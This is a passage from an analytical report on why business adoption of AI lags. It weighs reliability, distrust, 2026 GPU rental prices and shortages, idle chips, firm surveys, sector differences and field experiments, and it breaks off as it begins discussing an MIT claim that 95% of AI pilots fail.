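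Amodei says large companies are adopting Claude Code much faster than they adopted Anthropic's ordinary interface for software developers, and some are skipping parts of their usual purchasing process to get it. These companies presumably still have the same lawyers and security teams, so the better product seems to explain the faster uptake. Amodei has an interest in praising Claude Code, and it is easier to use as well as more capable, but the example suggests that an organisation's delays depend partly on how much it wants the product.

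If Patel is right, firms with the same tools and the same kind of work should also use AI about equally. Amodei's evidence counts against this, because start-ups adopt Claude Code months earlier than large companies that can buy the same product. Patel could answer that a few months is a short delay, or that the same agent makes more mistakes in a large company's old and tangled software. He would find it harder to explain lasting differences between firms with similar work, or a field where agents had passed realistic tests and nothing prevented firms from using them, but use was still low several years later.

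Evidence also comes from places with few organisational barriers. Patel runs a small business, needs nobody's approval and has probably spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for it, yet he still hires people for jobs that consist entirely of reading and writing text. Epoch AI's staff, who study AI professionally, have tried to automate their own work. Their experience is better evidence that AI lacks ability than a bank's would be, because it is hard to blame on nervous lawyers or old databases. However, both do work that depends on taste and judgement. The result is different in programming, where some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code themselves, according to Amodei.

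### Telling unreliability from distrust

Managers who refuse to use an agent may be reacting to its actual mistakes, to the mistakes of an older model, or to a lack of evidence either way. All three groups will probably say in a survey that they don't trust AI's accuracy, but a better model would quickly persuade only those reacting to the agent's actual mistakes.

Good evidence of reliability takes a lot of work to collect. After n tests without an error, one can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. If the insurer's pilot on 500 old claims had produced no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 wrong decisions a day among 10,000 claims. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 claims without an error. At three minutes each, checking them would take 150 staff hours, and the insurer might have to start again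 whenever its supplier changed the model.

A large insurer receives enough claims to do this within days. A small one with ten claims a day would need ten months, and its supplier would probably have released a new model by then. Both firms could therefore act sensibly and still use the same reliable tool very differently, which weakens the test of equal use across firms.

People's impressions are a poor substitute for this kind of testing. Patel mentions a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. The mistakes may also be getting harder to notice. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the new model's weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts. A client can check whether a court case exists, but needs an expert to recognise a weak legal argument.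 Some customers may therefore trust the same model too much and others too little.

An experiment could test whether managers limit their use of AI agents because they distrust them or because the agents are not reliable enough. Researchers could give some managers an accurate record of an agent's errors on work like their own, and give others a better agent with no record. If managers who saw the record used the agent more, distrust had been holding them back. If use rose only among those given the better agent, managers were probably right to doubt the old one.

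## What prices and rationing show about the demand for computing power

People who blame hardware and people who blame organisations, permission or reliability disagree first about whether customers want more compute than they can get. The most direct evidence is what suppliers charge for AI chips and what they do when chips run short. For most of 2026, both pointed to a shortage. In late November some chip rental prices fell sharply, and the reasons are still disputed.

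### How to recognise a shortage

A company without its own AI chips can rent them from a cloud company, usually at a price per chip per hour. If customers want more chips than suppliers have, rents should rise until some customers drop out. Suppliers may instead start waiting lists or cap each customer's use, and a developer that is short of chips may drop one product to keep another running. If there are more chips than customers want, rents should fall, customers should try to resell what they have rented, and chips should sit idle.

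Rents can also rise because chips cost more to buy. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that in early 2026 server makers raised their prices by more than the cost of memory and other parts had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned orders. That kept some chips off the rental market. But in June JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, up from 10.1 million in 2025 (Parekh, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, 2026). Since rents rose while shipments were growing by about 60%, higher costs can't be the whole explanation, and demand must have grown faster than supply.

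SemiAnalysis found customers renewing contracts for the ageing H100 at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as better chips arrived.

Posted prices can hide a shortage. Suppliers of on-demand chips, which customers rent without a long contract, usually keep prices fixed for months, so when demand rises, the chips are fully rented before the price changes. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines posted prices with a survey of contracts and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. The index for the H100 fell from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the typical one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, and on-demand H100s sold out.

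### The shortage, January to October

By March, even a small order was hard to fill. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s (a slightly newer chip), half the suppliers it asked had none. Some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour on Amazon's cloud for a B200, which is newer still. Others had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some tenants divided up their clusters and sublet them, apparently because scarce chips fetched a good price, though subletting normally suggests a surplus. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps to arrange rentals, so it gains from interest in this market.

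Other firms also saw a shortage, although they disagreed about its size. In April, the data firm Silicon Data found that some customers were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The same month, Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reported that B200 rents had risen 114% in six weeks, from $2.31 to $4.95, on an index run by Ornn, a trading platform. By May, a more typical rise in chip rents was about 30%. In July, Silicon Data's chief executive said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices for on-demand chips from specialised cloud companies had risen only 15% to 20% since January. Prices in a thinly traded market for one new chip can easily move much further than posted prices.

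Developers were also rationing their models. By May, Anthropic was limiting how much its customers could use at peak hours. Such limits imply a shortage only at certain times of day. Suppose a provider can handle 100 million requests an hour, and customers send 120 million an hour for six busy hours and 60 million an hour for the other 18. The provider turns away 120 million requests a day, yet 30% of its capacity over the whole day goes unused. Either more chips or a discount for work that can wait until night would help in the busy hours.

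In June, Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply as much capacity as Meta wanted. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the limits also affected several other clients. This is about the clearest case on record in which more computing capacity alone would have increased deployment, since Meta could pay, had already approved the models, and was using them to remove scams and harmful posts. Rivalry with Meta would not explain why Google also limited the other clients. Meta lost less deployment than the cap suggests, because it moved some of the work to its own model and told staff to use tokens more efficiently.

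The shortage continued into the autumn. In October, bitter rivals were forming alliances to get computing power and executives were stepping in personally, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026). In November, start-ups that rent chips and resell the capacity were finding it harder to get enough, and some had begun to buy their own, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. B200 rents had started to fall by late November but were still 48% higher than in late August.

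### The fall in late November

The first clear sign of a change came from SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic, Google and smaller customers. It cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for about $5 an hour, around 23% below the market rate.

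Within days, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. According to Cailianshe's *Nvidia Chip Rents Reportedly Plunge by Up to 40%* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, it found that rents in multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Other measures showed much smaller falls, and one showed a rise.

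| What was measured | Chips | Period | Change in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contracts, from The Information | Some of Nvidia's most advanced | A few weeks in November | −30% to −40% |
| SpaceX's price for small clusters | Blackwell | November | −20% to −35% |
| New three- to five-year leases at one start-up, Featherless AI | B200 and B300 | Compared with October's average | −20% |
| Contracts tracked by SemiAnalysis | B300 and GB300 | November | −10% |
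| Ornn's index | B300 | Month to 1 December | −11% |
| Ornn's index | B200 | Month to 1 December | −2% |
| Ornn's index | H200 | Month to 1 December | +8% |

The Ornn figures come from Ruan (2026), who checked the reported fall against two price platforms in an article for the Chinese newspaper Securities Times. The starting date makes a large difference. Ruan found that the H200's rent had risen 8% over a month, but Parekh, using the same index, found that it had fallen 16% since early November. Both can be right if the rent jumped from about $6.20 to nearly $7.80 at the start of the month and then dropped to about $6.50.

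Contract length explains part of the remaining gap. A three-year rent depends on what both sides expect chips to be worth in the second and third years. If they expect a chip to earn $6 an hour this year, $5 next year and $4 the year after, a fair fixed rent is about $5. If they now expect many new chips to halve the later figures, to $2.50 and $2, the fair rent falls by 30% to $3.50, although the chip still earns $6 today. A steep fall in long contracts alongside a small one in short rentals therefore suggests that traders expect compute to become less scarce, or old chips to become obsolete sooner, and is much weaker evidence that compute was plentiful in November.

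Rents also fell from a very high level. SpaceX's reduced price of $5 for an old H200 was slightly more than the newer B200 had cost on Ornn's index in April. On GetDeploying, the second platform Ruan checked, rents had risen 80% for the B300 and 32% for the H100 since December 2025, even after November's falls.

Large clusters seem to have become more expensive to rent. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters cost more, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has chips to rent out, so he has a reason to say this, and no published index tracks the two kinds of cluster separately. But his claim is plausible, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly over a very fast network, whereas a small cluster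 is often enough to run a finished one. If Musk is right, part of the remaining shortage is in computing power for training models rather than deploying them.

The two still compete for chips. In early December Musk was looking to rent chips for Grok, SpaceX's chatbot, so that the company could use one of its own data centres entirely for training. He wanted only GB300s that were already switched on, according to Wallstreetcn's *Nvidia's Top GPU Prices Post First Monthly Fall* (2026), another Chinese report. A company can evidently cut its rents for some customers while it is short of the chips it needs that week.

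### Which explanations would mean weak demand

In November the American government changed its export rules, blocking Chinese AI companies from using advanced Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia, as they had been doing. Wallstreetcn reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that this made about 300 megawatts of capacity once rented to overseas customers available for new tenants, equivalent to roughly 144,000 chips if all were GB300s. That capacity is only about 1% of the world's AI data-centre total at the end of 2025. But cloud companies had committed nearly all their new chips to contracts of up to five years, leaving few for shorter rentals, so a small addition could change the price a lot.

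This explanation doesn't imply weak demand, because the Chinese companies presumably still want the chips but can no longer use them. American customers get cheaper compute because the law has excluded those companies, so a legal limit on deployment in one country looks like a surplus of hardware in another.

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in prices mostly to new supply. A project led by Nvidia is bringing more than 600 megawatts online with several smaller cloud companies, largely for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts. By early December, a customer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and bargain over the price, which had been almost impossible for most of the year. SemiAnalysis adds that trading recovered as prices fell. If customers rent more chips as the price falls, supply has probably grown, because a collapse in demand would lead them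 to rent fewer.

The effect of costlier finance is harder to interpret. AI developers buy many of their chips with investors' money, so when borrowing costs rise they order less, even if demand from their own customers hasn't changed. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, notes that OpenAI was struggling to complete a funding round after lowering its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Some newer cloud companies may also have cut rents just to keep cash coming in. In July, SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* had warned that lenders relied on guarantees from the largest cloud companies, which can't guarantee every project. Weak finance does reduce demand for chips, but that reduction is weak evidence of how much people want to use AI. The same caution applies to the spring shortage, because SemiAnalysis listed new investment in AI developers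 among its causes.

Unfinished data centres could explain the unsold servers. A company whose building is a year late can't use its servers yet and may cancel the order or sell them. Chips in a warehouse then get cheaper while running chips stay expensive. This fits both Musk's refusal to consider anything not yet switched on and the argument that electricity and sites are the limit. But late buildings can't explain why SpaceX cut the rent on clusters that were already running.

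Over-ordering is the explanation most likely to involve weak demand. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they didn't need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). One was a well-known company with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month, which may have expected more customers than it got. But a shortage also gives companies a good reason to rent too much. In the spring, those with on-demand chips refused to give them back in case they couldn't get them again. Once chips become easier to find, all these companies can release their spares at about the same time. If so, the spring shortage and the November surplus were both somewhat smaller than they looked.

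Anthropic's decision about the H200s is weak evidence of over-ordering. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so 50,000 of them equal roughly 4% of the computing power Epoch AI estimated Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. McKay reports that Anthropic was still taking on spare capacity from SpaceX.

Spending on AI gives more reason to doubt demand. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. Usage surged, but spending slowed sharply. An economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because cheap models now did much of their work. McKay, citing Ramp and the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes total spending as stalled.

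Use of AI can grow quickly while spending on it stalls. Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% between late August and late November, so its customers would have had to buy almost twice as many tokens to spend the same amount. The effect on demand for chips depends on why prices fell. If customers are switching to smaller models, each token needs less chip time. If developers are merely undercutting each other, as Phillips says OpenAI and Anthropic are, each token needs as much chip time as before but earns the developer less. Both seem to be happening, so spending alone doesn't show whether demand for chips has weakened.

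The evidence up to early December fits a rapid increase in supply better than a collapse in demand. McKay reports that the main rent indexes were holding fairly steady. But these indexes draw mostly on specialised cloud companies, and the largest cloud companies, which account for far more of the demand for chips, could be in a different position.

### Chips that sit idle

Much computing power sits unused, which seems odd if compute limits deployment. In September, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed people at organisations with at least 100 employees and consultants who serve such organisations. Among those running AI in production, 81% said the chips they used sat idle at least half the time. Sherman's opinion piece *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (2026) had gone further in June, contrasting enterprises that left chips idle with start-ups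 that couldn't get any.

The survey had only 102 respondents, and the 81% applies to those whose organisations already ran AI in production. Even if all 102 did, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. The August result was 80%, so the figure is probably not due to chance. But the survey counts each organisation equally, whether it has eight chips or 8,000, so a few large users could keep most of the chips busy while four-fifths of organisations left theirs idle.

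The respondents were also estimating. Only 22% of the full sample said they rigorously tracked the return on their AI infrastructure, and many may know as little about how heavily their chips are used. Someone who uses a model through Google's cloud can't easily see whether the chips running it are busy.

Chips can also be "idle at least half the time" without being surplus. A chip that runs at full capacity for a 40-hour office week and is unused otherwise is idle for 76% of the week's 168 hours. Its owner may have only as many chips as staff need at the busiest time of day. To use fewer, the company would have to spread the work over nights and weekends or share the chips with someone in another time zone.

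Chips can sit idle at one company while Google has a shortage, because sharing them is difficult. An insurer with 64 chips in its basement can't easily lend them to a model developer overnight. Its security team would object, the network is too slow for training, and the income might not cover the cost of the contract. The insurer also gets fewer tokens from each chip than a large provider does, because each fetch of the model's weights serves fewer users. Moving the work to a shared cloud would make better use of the chips, but companies that keep them in-house for privacy or control give up that efficiency.

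VentureBeat's survey is reasonable evidence that compute isn't what limits AI inside most of the organisations that answered. More chips would do little for a company that can't fully use the ones it has. Yet 63% of all respondents planned to adopt a new, additional or replacement computing platform within a year, and only 10% had a finance-approved figure for the return on their existing one. Some may be replacing chips that don't suit their work. Others are probably buying computing power because that is easier than reorganising a department. SemiAnalysis wrote in April that the value of AI tools was "now a settled question", with returns of five to ten times their cost, but few of these companies could have shown such returns.

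### Customers who never enter the market

Chip rental prices reflect only the demand of people who try to rent. A hospital whose lawyers have forbidden an AI system doesn't bid for chips, and neither does a firm whose managers can't think of a use for AI.

Suppose 1,000 firms could each make good use of 100 chips, but only 200 have the permission and skills to do so. Those 200 want 20,000 chips and the market has 15,000, so rents rise and newspapers report a shortage. If suppliers then double the number of chips to 30,000, the 200 firms take only 20,000, so 10,000 sit idle, rents collapse and newspapers report a glut. The figures never include the 80,000 chips that the other 800 firms could have used throughout.

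The high rents of 2026 therefore show that the firms already using AI heavily wanted more compute than they could get, but not that most firms did. A lasting fall in rents would be equally ambiguous. It could mean that people had found all the uses they wanted for AI, or that the firms able to use it had run out of work to give it while everyone else was still waiting for approval. Finding out which was true would require asking the firms that weren't buying compute.

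## What surveys and usage records show about why adoption lags

Firms that never try to buy AI don't affect chip prices, so learning what stops them requires asking them or observing what they do. Statistics offices in several countries now survey firms about this, and AI developers and payment companies hold records of actual use. Based on this evidence, a chip shortage probably doesn't explain most non-use, but it is much less clear which of the other explanations is right.

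### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function over the previous two weeks. In the survey covering late September and early October 2026, 24.6% said they had, up from 17.3% eleven months earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Census Bureau has changed the question. Until November 2025 it asked firms only whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Some owners thought the old question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as producing anything, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. On 19 October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence"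 with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. Willison (2026) points out in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that this could affect the answers too.

In the European Union, 20% of businesses used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). That was 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024, and national figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark (The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). In Britain, use rose from about 12% of businesses in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, according to the ONS, the country's statistics office. The EU and British figures exclude firms with fewer than ten employees, but the American figure includes them.

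Other ways of measuring adoption give very different results, even within one country.

| Measure of AI use in the United States | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Early October 2026 |
| The same measure, weighted by number of employees | 32% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Workers who used generative AI for their job | 43% | Early 2026 |
| Firms that paid for an AI product, among Ramp's customers | Over 50% | September 2026 |
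| Firms using at least one AI technology, according to their executives | 78% | Published early 2026 |

The Census Bureau's main figure gives every firm equal weight, so a three-person roofing firm counts as much as a national bank. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that weighting by employees raised the share using AI last winter from 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. The figure of more than half comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which relies on payments by customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Those customers aren't a random sample of American firms, so the figure could be too high for the whole economy. It also overlooks some users because the data miss free tools and AI built into other software.

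Managers don't always know whether their staff use AI, either. In Britain, 55% of employees told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, while only 35% of businesses reported using it. Official statistics can therefore count a firm as a non-user even when half its staff use chatbots for work.

### The reasons non-users give

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau also asked businesses that had no plans to use AI, and only those businesses, "Why does this business not plan to use Artificial Intelligence (AI) during the next ..." (wording from the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*). They were 56% of the total. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) gives the answers for North Carolina, where firms use AI about as much as the national average. The most common reason, given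 by 63%, was that AI was not applicable to the business. Only 13% thought the technology was too immature, 7% found it too expensive and 6% lacked skilled staff.

Eurostat's 2025 results appear to show the opposite, but they cover only firms that had considered using AI and didn't use it, which were 11% of all EU firms in the survey. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis from the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce (BCCI), reports that 70% of these firms said they lacked the expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences, and only 18% thought AI would not be useful. The table converts both sets of answers to shares of all firms.

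| Reason | North Carolina: firms with no plans to use AI | North Carolina: all firms | EU: non-users that had considered AI | EU: all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable or not useful | 63% | 36% | 18% | 2% |
| Lack of knowledge or expertise | 22% | 12% | 70% | 8% |
| Privacy or security | 22% | 12% | 53% | 6% |

About 20% of EU firms used AI and another 11% had considered it but held back, so Eurostat has no reasons for non-use from the remaining 69%. Many of those firms would probably have answered in the American survey that AI was not applicable to them. The two surveys are therefore compatible. Most non-users have never seen a reason to try AI, while the few that considered it mostly blame missing skills and unclear rules for not going ahead.

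British data fit this reading. In June 2026, 41% of firms told the ONS that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Only 35% used AI, so at least 6% neither used it nor reported anything stopping them. About 62% of firms that said they lacked AI expertise were training their staff in it, compared with 26% of those that reported no barriers. A survey of barriers therefore partly measures who has begun to adopt, and a country where more firms complain about skills isn't necessarily further behind.

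*Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that a lack of skills was also the main obstacle in a euro-area study that included firms using AI only sparingly, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. All these answers favour organisational and legal explanations over hardware, but they come only from firms that had got far enough to meet an obstacle.

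### What "not applicable" can mean

The survey answer "not applicable" can cover several reasons for not using AI. A roofer who ticks it may be right, because AI can't lay tiles. Or he may not know that AI could write his quotes, or he may have tried a chatbot two years ago and found its quotes useless. Information would help if he doesn't know what AI can do, and a better product would help if the chatbot let him down, but a firm that has correctly judged that AI has little to offer it needs no remedy.

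It is hard to tell from evidence on very small firms whether owners who see no use for AI are mistaken. *The Main Street AI Paradox*, from the American small-business organisation AEO, reports that 32% of people who run a business alone consider AI irrelevant to it, while 92% of those who adopted it reported a positive effect. But people adopt AI when they expect it to help, so a freelance copywriter's good results tell us little about whether it would help a window cleaner.

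Some firms that don't need AI this year may also want it when the products change. A roofer might have no use for a chatbot but plenty of use for an agent that answers the phone, books visits and chases late payers. He would still tick "not applicable" on a survey, and researchers would count him as uninterested when he was waiting for something more reliable.

Hardly any respondent could identify a shortage of chips, because an ordinary firm would experience it as a high price or a cap on use, like the one Google imposed on Meta. In North Carolina only 7% of firms with no plans to use AI found it too expensive, and in Britain between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on size, named cost as a barrier. Even if a chip shortage caused all of those answers, it would explain only a small part of non-use.

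Usage records also suggest that price had a modest effect, at least before the shortage of 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that when one kind of task cost its business customers 1% more than another, they used it only about 0.3% less, after allowing for other differences. If that relationship held when prices changed, halving the price would raise use by a little under a quarter. It may not hold, because the estimate comes from comparing different tasks at one time. The data also leave out firms that had not signed up.

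These surveys are also a poor test of the hardware argument because they count firms, whereas a chip shortage mainly affects the firms that use the most tokens. The Census Bureau would count Meta as one AI user both before and after Google cut Meta's supply, and would not ask Meta why it didn't use more.

Comparing firms' plans with later adoption helps show why adoption lags without relying on the reasons firms give. If shortages or refusals often blocked firms that wanted AI, adoption should keep falling short of what firms expected. In late 2025, just over 20% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper. Some firms that expected to use AI may have failed to adopt it while others adopted it unexpectedly, so the match doesn't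 prove that every firm that wanted AI got it. Firms also overestimated growth in 2023, when they expected the number of users to rise by over a quarter in six months and it rose by 14%. But the recent figures suggest that most of the lag comes from firms that aren't trying to adopt AI.

### Wide but shallow use

Workers have taken up generative AI quickly by historical standards. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about 39% of American adults under 65 had used it less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and personal computers about 20% three years after the first mass-market model. At work, generative AI had spread at about the same speed as the personal computer. By November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, up almost ten percentage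 points in a year, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

The comparison overstates how fast AI is changing the economy, because a household in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine to count as a computer user, while people who tried ChatGPT already had a computer and an internet connection. Still, it shows that a large part of the workforce had access to AI and was willing to try it.

Trying it rarely led to much more. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Of the firms whose staff used generative AI, 85% used it for writing or editing. Tabarrok reports that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Other surveys give similar results:

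- In Britain, only 10% of the businesses using AI told ONS that they used it extensively.
- Across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms over three years, according to Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*.
- Most smaller EU companies using AI or automated management tools called their use limited and experimental, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

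This finding fits the view that organisations change too slowly. If AI pays off only after a firm rebuilds its work, and 64% of adopters have rebuilt nothing, small gains are to be expected. The finding fits the reliability argument almost as well, because a manager who can't trust an agent with a whole process has no reason to redesign the process around it.

Heavy use is concentrated in a small group. OpenAI's records of its business customers show that workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median user, and 17 times as many about coding, according to LeadDev's *OpenAI report* (2025). The gap between firms was smaller, with leading firms sending about twice as many messages per employee as the median firm. OpenAI concluded that "organizational readiness" had replaced model performance as the main constraint. As with its earlier figures on the capability overhang,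 OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells to the organisations it calls unready. A gap between colleagues at the same company is also hard to attribute to the company alone.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, August 2026) found that in most American occupations and tasks where workers use generative AI, fewer than half of them do so. People doing very similar work therefore make different choices, which is hard to explain by reliability alone, since the models are as reliable for one bookkeeper as for the next. The workers may have different employers, rules, software or tastes. Nearly half of workers who don't use AI object to it on ethical grounds or worry about privacy and security, according to Gallup figures in *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026).

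### Software compared with health care

Software development has adopted AI faster than almost any other field. The work is digital and easy to test, and it needs little approval. In health care, by contrast, many records are in old systems or on paper, a wrong diagnosis may not be discovered for months, and a doctor must sign the result.

The share of firms using AI differs less between lightly and heavily regulated sectors than one might expect. Last winter 38% of American businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18% in November 2025, about the national average, to 27.6% by early October 2026, which was above average. Retail, where few rules restrict AI, was at 13% last winter, and construction was at 9%. Finance, one of the most heavily regulated sectors, was near the top at 30%.

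Finance also ranks second in Ramp's payment data, but health care ranks below manufacturing and retail. Health care may rank low because clinics get much of their AI through medical-record software they already pay for, which Ramp can't identify as AI spending. Both sources suggest that regulation is a poor predictor of whether a firm uses AI at all; whether the work is done on a screen seems to matter more.

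Regulation may have a larger effect on what a firm uses AI for than on whether it uses AI at all. A clinic counts as a user once a doctor lets AI draft her notes, even if the clinic isn't allowed to let AI read a scan alone. A software company can give an AI agent the central part of its work. Both count as users, so the difference shows up in token use but not in the number of firms that have adopted AI.

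About 13% of American firms using generative AI use it for coding, according to Tabarrok. Since about 21% of all firms have staff who use generative AI, fewer than 3% of American businesses use it to write software. Yet computing and mathematical tasks, most of them programming, made up 44% of the traffic from business customers in Anthropic's September 2025 report. Anthropic is especially popular with programmers, so programming's share of its traffic is higher than in the industry as a whole. Bick and colleagues warn that chat records are hard to match to occupations, because software tends to sort conversations into activities common to many jobs. Even so, a small minority of firms accounts for a large part of the demand for compute.

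A hospital and a software company can buy the same model at the same price per token. Scarce chips may limit how much AI both use, and the hospital may get less value from each token, but a shortage alone can't explain why the software company uses so many more tokens. Software's lead is therefore good evidence that something besides hardware keeps AI out of most other work.

It is hard to tell why software has adopted AI faster than medicine, because software has checkable output, digital tools and light approval all at once, and AI developers have also put special effort into training models to write code. Separating these causes requires cases in which only one of them differs. A bank's programmers and a start-up's programmers write similar code and can test it in the same way, but the bank has far more approvals to get through. According to Anthropic's chief executive, large companies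 adopt its coding agent many months after start-ups do. If heavy approval adds only months, most of the gap between software and medicine must have other causes, probably how easily people can check the work or connect AI to it. Insurance claims would be another useful case, since they are largely digital but hard to check.

### Experiments and similar firms

A firm that uses a lot of AI usually differs from one that doesn't in several other ways. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that well-managed firms in Britain are more likely to adopt AI, and that good management is more closely linked to adopting AI than to adopting other technologies. Firms that are good at setting targets were especially likely to adopt it. Good management may help a firm to use AI, or good managers may be quicker to try anything new that works. Experiments can avoid this problem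 by giving access or information to randomly chosen people.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest workplace trials of AI, which Microsoft researchers ran with over 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Randomly chosen workers got an AI assistant inside the email and document programs they already used, and needed no budget, new software or further permission. Nearly 40% of them used it regularly over the six months. Those who used it spent half an hour less a week reading email and finished documents 12% faster. Many of these workers had been waiting only for a licence, so access raised use considerably, but more than half still did not use it regularly. The assistant of that period was much weaker than current ones, and the workers could not redesign their jobs around it.

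A Danish experiment tested whether workers weren't using ChatGPT because they didn't know how much it could help them. In *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, and told a random group how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their own tasks. The information changed these workers' beliefs and intentions, but had little effect on whether they later used ChatGPT. Many had said that their employers restricted its use or that they needed training. If American owners who call AI "not applicable" are like these workers, telling them about its benefits will have little effect on whether they adopt it.

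Employers seem to have more influence. In the same researchers' later survey of Danish workplaces, 83% of workers used chatbots when their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% when their employer didn't. The employers were not chosen at random, and those with the most suitable work may have been the keenest to encourage chatbot use. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a manager's attitude matters, and that attitude is one of the easier things to change.

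The closest comparison of similar firms with the same tools comes from a Chinese e-commerce platform. In 2024 the platform added generative AI to the software merchants used to run their shops, giving them all ready-made tools for jobs such as writing product pages. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) matched smaller merchants that used the tools with similar ones that didn't and compared how their sales changed. Adopters' monthly sales rose 51.6% more than non-adopters'. Nearly all the gain came from selling to more people, since orders rose 47% and sales per order only about 3%. The smallest merchants had the largest percentage gains.

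None of these merchants had to find chips, connect databases or get a lawyer's approval, yet some didn't use the tools. If they would have gained as much as the adopters, they were giving up a third of their potential sales, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's claim that firms quickly adopt AI that works. But matching can't remove every difference between adopters and non-adopters. A merchant about to launch new products has more reason to try a tool that writes product pages, and would have grown anyway. Barwick and colleagues also used a second statistical method to address this problem and got similar results.

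Firms that hold back may also be right to expect smaller gains from AI. In an experiment with Kenyan small businesses (Otis and colleagues, 2023, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*), access to an AI adviser improved results by about 15% for owners who were already doing well and worsened them by about 8% for struggling owners. Giving advice is different from writing product pages, and the model is now old. Still, a reluctant owner can't predict her own firm's results from the average gain among firms that chose AI.

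### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Since August 2025, people on both sides of this debate have cited an MIT finding that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, an MIT group that works on infrastructure for AI agents. In the first half of 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

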